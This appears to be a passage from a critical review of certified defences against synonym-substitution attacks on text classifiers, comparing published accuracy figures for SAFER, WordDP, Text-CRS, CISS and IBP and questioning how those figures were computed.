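|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.2% | 19.4% | all attacked texts |
| IBP | 72.2% | 82.3% | all attacked texts |
| DNE | 82.3% | 90.9% | all attacked texts |
| SAFER | 72.7% | 64.7% | probably only those with a certified original |
| WordDP | 97.2% | 71.9% | only those with a certified original |

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) is a defence that blends a word's vector with those of its synonyms and provides no certificates. The table's description of SAFER is uncertain. Wang and colleagues say they compared SAFER with WordDP on conditional accuracy, but elsewhere they describe the baseline figures in general as conventional accuracy.

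WordDP's 97.2% is not comparable with DNE's 82.3% because it excludes every review that WordDP could not certify and is the highest value among all the settings of ε and L that Wang and colleagues tried. They report that WordDP's conventional accuracy is lower than its conditional accuracy, so a like-for-like comparison would reduce its lead on IMDB and put it further behind IBP and DNE on AG News.

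Wang and colleagues also found that conditional accuracy rises with ε, which they attribute to less randomness in the predictions. This explanation is doubtful because less randomness brings WordDP closer to the network's own prediction for the attacked text, which on IMDB is wrong 83% of the time. More likely, a higher ε makes certificates harder to get, so only the clearest reviews remain in the count, and those are hard to attack anyway.

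The same paper makes a fairer comparison by plotting conditional accuracy against the share of texts certified. In that plot, WordDP beats SAFER on both measures with L = 20 and L = 40.

### Why certified texts still failed

Even at its best setting, WordDP mislabelled the attacked versions of 28.1% of the AG News articles it had certified. Wang and colleagues report that it labels nearly all clean texts correctly, so its conditional accuracy would be close to 100% if its certificates were sound and covered this attack. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

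One possible explanation is that the attack used words outside the synonym table. Wang and colleagues propose a table based on GloVe, while PWWS uses WordNet, and the two probably share few synonyms, as Chiang and Lee's count of GloVe neighbours suggests. PWWS also replaces names with similar names, which an ordinary synonym table would not list. News articles contain many names, which could partly explain why WordDP did so much worse on AG News than on IMDB. Wang and colleagues tested only attacked texts with at most L changed words, but that limit does not restrict which words the attack can use.

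The other explanation is that the certificates were wrong. WordDP's proof fails when the original and the attacked text have different candidate sets, so the classifier may give a different label to a permitted rewording of a certified text.

SAFER's results suggest that words outside the table are a likelier main cause of WordDP's failures than false certificates. If SAFER's figures are conditional accuracies, it mislabelled the attacked versions of 27.3% of its certified reviews and 35.3% of its certified articles. SAFER's proof is valid, so false certificates cannot explain these errors unless the program that computed the certificates had a bug. Words outside the table can explain them, and WordDP faced the same attack. Some of WordDP's certificates could still be false.

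A simple check would separate the two explanations:

1. Collect the certified texts whose label changed under attack. Counting changed labels instead of wrong ones keeps out the texts that the method had already mislabelled.
2. Look up every replacement in the defender's table. If one is missing, the certificate never covered that attack.
3. If all of them are listed and there are no more than L, repeat the vote on both texts with a much larger sample. If the label still changes, the certificate was false.

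PWWS may have produced few texts that pass the second step, so a better experiment would restrict the attack to the defender's table from the start. The two-word "dull film" example proved that false certificates are possible, and this experiment would measure how often they occur with a real network. For short texts, a program could do this without sampling. For example, a 20-word sentence with five options per word, all synonyms of one another, has 80 possible attacked versions when L = 1. Their candidate sets together contain only 3,121 sentences, because each candidate is at most two swaps from the original. A network that labels 1,000 sentences per second could score them all in about three seconds, which would give WordDP's exact averages for the original and every attacked version.

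### A clean accuracy that is too good

The claim that WordDP labels nearly 100% of clean texts correctly is odd, since the LSTM inside it labels only 88.4% and 91.8% correctly. WordDP gives more weight to sentences that the network scores similarly to the input, so the smoothed classifier should mostly repeat the network's answers, including its mistakes. Training on reworded texts may correct some of these mistakes, but it is hard to see how it could correct almost all of them.

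The most likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues tested only texts that the LSTM had labelled correctly. This is common in attack experiments, because an attacker has no reason to alter a text that the classifier already gets wrong. The LSTM's clean accuracy on those texts would then be 100%, and WordDP's would be close to that. They may instead have counted a prediction as correct when it matched the LSTM's label rather than the true one.

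On either reading, WordDP's certified accuracy is too high by the usual definition. If 55% of the correctly classified IMDB reviews have certificates, that is about 49% of all reviews. SAFER counts a misclassified review as a failure, so its published figures aren't inflated in this way.

### Certified against how many swaps?

Text-CRS, which draws nearer synonyms more often, seems to outperform SAFER and CISS, the method that adds noise inside the network. Zhang and colleagues compared all three in 2023 on 500 texts from each of three datasets. They drew 100,000 random versions per text and certified with 99.9% confidence. The table lists certified accuracy against synonym substitution at low, medium and high noise, which correspond to lists of 50, 100 and 250 words. CISS was available only for BERT.

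| Dataset and network | SAFER (%) | CISS (%) | Text-CRS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, LSTM | 86.4 / 85.2 / 83.2 | – | 88.8 / 88.6 / 87.0 |
| AG News, BERT | 92.0 / 89.2 / 87.2 | 85.6 / 86.8 / 85.6 | 92.8 / 92.0 / 91.2 |
| Amazon, LSTM | 82.8 / 80.0 / 80.2 | – | 82.6 / 82.4 / 83.6 |
| Amazon, BERT | 90.2 / 86.4 / 86.2 | 84.4 / 83.4 / 83.2 | 93.6 / 90.2 / 87.6 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 77.8 / 77.6 / 77.0 | – | 84.0 / 81.6 / 78.8 |
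| IMDB, BERT | 86.4 / 82.8 / 75.8 | 84.8 / 82.4 / 84.0 | 89.6 / 83.6 / 78.8 |

Two of Zhang and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that Text-CRS is more accurate in all settings. SAFER beats it by 0.2 points, or one review, with an LSTM on Amazon at low noise, and CISS beats it by 5.2 points, or 26 reviews, with BERT on IMDB at high noise. Some of Text-CRS's leads are also small, such as its four-article lead over SAFER with BERT on AG News at low noise.

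A bigger problem is that the published comparison omits the size of attack these certificates cover. The certification procedure in the paper's appendix returns a label and a radius whenever the lower bound on the leading label's vote exceeds one half. At low noise, however, a label needs about 55% of the vote to be safe from even one swap to a nearest synonym. The comparison seems to count every text that passes one half as certified, which would fit the high scores but amount to a radius of zero, covering no substitutions. If so, the Text-CRS column is close to clean accuracy, because it gives the share of unaltered texts for which the vote is both correct and clear.

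The SAFER column may follow the same rule. In Ye and colleagues' experiment with K, certified accuracy rose when the lists grew from 50 to 100 words. Here SAFER's score falls over the same range in all six rows, as clean accuracy would. If both columns ignore attacks, the comparison is fair but measures only which noise reduces accuracy on clean texts less. If SAFER's column uses its own certificate, the comparison is unfair to SAFER, because its column covers the replacement of every word while the Text-CRS column covers no attacks.

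Zhang and colleagues also plot certified accuracy against the radius. It falls as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero. The sample size partly explains the drop, because even 100,000 unanimous votes leave a little doubt about the true share. By the published formula, such a vote gives a radius of about 89 at low noise, 178 at medium noise and 444 at high noise. The earlier example review, with 33 replaceable words, needs a radius of 264 to match SAFER's guarantee. Only the high-noise setting can reach this, and Text-CRS has its lowest IMDB scores at that setting. The radius is also proved only for idealised synonym lists.

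### Attacks aimed at a different classifier

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% for Text-CRS and call it a 64% improvement on earlier methods. The average covers five attacks, of which only TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. SAFER scores zero on the other four because it has no certificate for reordering, inserting or deleting words. Under TextFooler alone, Text-CRS averages 88.0% and SAFER 86.5%.

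In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues took texts from attacks on an undefended network, kept only those that fooled it, and gave them to the defended classifiers. The undefended network therefore scores 0%. A second undefended network, trained separately, might also label many of these texts correctly, but the comparison doesn't include one, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from the defence.

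SAFER did fairly well on attacks that its certificate doesn't cover. On average, it correctly labelled 80.0% of texts with reordered words, 71.8% of those with inserted synonyms and 66.8% of those with deleted words. An attacker who could test each change against SAFER itself would probably cause more errors.

Zhang and colleagues reported 83.8% accuracy for SAFER with BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, using texts that had fooled another network. Bouri and Saoud reported only 9.5% for the same attack and dataset, though they may have attacked the base classifier without the vote. Resolving the difference would require running TextFooler against the vote itself, once with its own word list and once with SAFER's table. With SAFER's table, accuracy should not fall below certified accuracy, apart from sampling error, but there is no such lower limit with TextFooler's list.

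WordDP's results also suggest that the attack was weak. When Wang and colleagues fixed the defence at L = 40 and let the attacker change more words, WordDP's accuracy rose. They explain that PWWS texts with many changes are harder to produce but easier to defend against. That may be true of PWWS, but a larger allowance cannot weaken the best possible attack, because an attacker who may change 40 words can also stop after ten. The experiment therefore shows how WordDP copes with PWWS, but provides little evidence of its accuracy against a stronger attack.

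Zhao and colleagues tested CISS in 2022 with a stronger attack, ASCC, which searches among blends of synonym vectors for the most harmful one and then turns the result back into words. The attack reduced plain BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 5.7%, while CISS still classified 78.3% of reviews correctly. CISS's certified accuracy was 76.5%, so its accuracy against a perfect attacker who uses the same synonym table must lie between 76.5% and 78.3%, apart from sampling error.

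Zhao and colleagues' figures for SAFER under ASCC are suspicious because its accuracy under attack is identical to its certified accuracy, at 69.20% on IMDB and 80.63% on Yelp, a set of restaurant and business reviews. If these results are real, the attack succeeded on every review that SAFER labelled correctly but could not certify. SAFER's bound assumes the worst possible base classifier, so the attack should have failed on at least a few of those reviews. Zhao and colleagues may have copied the certified figures into the attack results.

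### One method, several scores

Zhao and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 69.20% for SAFER on IMDB, which is surprisingly low because Ye and colleagues had reported 87.35% for SAFER with BERT on the same dataset. The table lists the certified accuracies on IMDB for the same methods in different experiments.

| Method and network | SAFER experiments (2020) | CISS experiments (2022) | Text-CRS experiments (2023) |
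|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CNN | 79.7% | 68.6% | – |
| SAFER, BERT | 87.4% | 69.2% | 75.8% to 86.4% |
| CISS, BERT | – | 76.5% | 82.4% to 84.8% |

Jia and colleagues originally reported yet another figure for IBP, 74.2%. The ranking of the methods also changes between experiments. CISS beats SAFER by seven points in the 2022 experiments, but in the 2023 experiments SAFER is ahead at low and medium noise and CISS at high noise. On Yelp, Zhao and colleagues found that IBP with a small CNN certified 83.8% of reviews and SAFER with BERT 80.6%, the reverse of the order in SAFER's 2020 results on IMDB.

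The synonym table is probably the main reason for SAFER's drop of 18 points. Zhao and colleagues used the table of Jia and colleagues, which they describe as more complicated than SAFER's own. It contains a very large group of linked words, so SAFER's random sentences include many unrelated words. Zhao and colleagues report that SAFER's clean accuracy had to fall from 96% to 82% to gain some robustness. The 82% is consistent with their Yelp result, where SAFER certified 80.6%. If the 82% refers to Yelp, SAFER certified nearly every review it labelled correctly, and almost all of the loss came from random sentences too distorted to label.

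SAFER's 87.35% therefore depends on the synonym table used as well as on the method. Covering more synonyms is likely to lower the figure, and the 2022 experiments suggest that the drop can be large.

A different number of classes can distort a comparison even more. SAFER's certified accuracy on Amazon is 24.92% in the 2020 experiments, which used five rating classes, and between 80.0% and 90.2% in the 2023 experiments, which used only two classes, positive and negative.

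The attack sizes differ too. Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word, Wang and colleagues set a limit L, and the main results for Text-CRS probably allow no change. Wang and colleagues may also have left out the texts their network got wrong. Sampling has a smaller effect on the scores. SAFER's original test used 5,000 random sentences with 99% confidence, compared with 100,000 and 99.9% for Text-CRS.

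Newer papers do not always test SAFER or WordDP. *CluCERT* cites both but compares its own method only with RanMASK and SelfDenoise, which hide words instead of drawing synonyms from a table. With GPT-3.5 on AG News, it reports an average certified radius of 3.51 changed words, against 2.78 for RanMASK and 3.08 for SelfDenoise. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, the average is 1.58, against 1.24 for RanMASK and 1.38 for SelfDenoise.

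None of these numbers can be compared with SAFER's certified accuracy, which covers changes to every word. They also apply only to a shortened text, which contains the informative words that the language model selects before certification. But an attacker changes the full text, and changing one word could make the model select different words. The shortened texts might then differ in more words than the radius allows.
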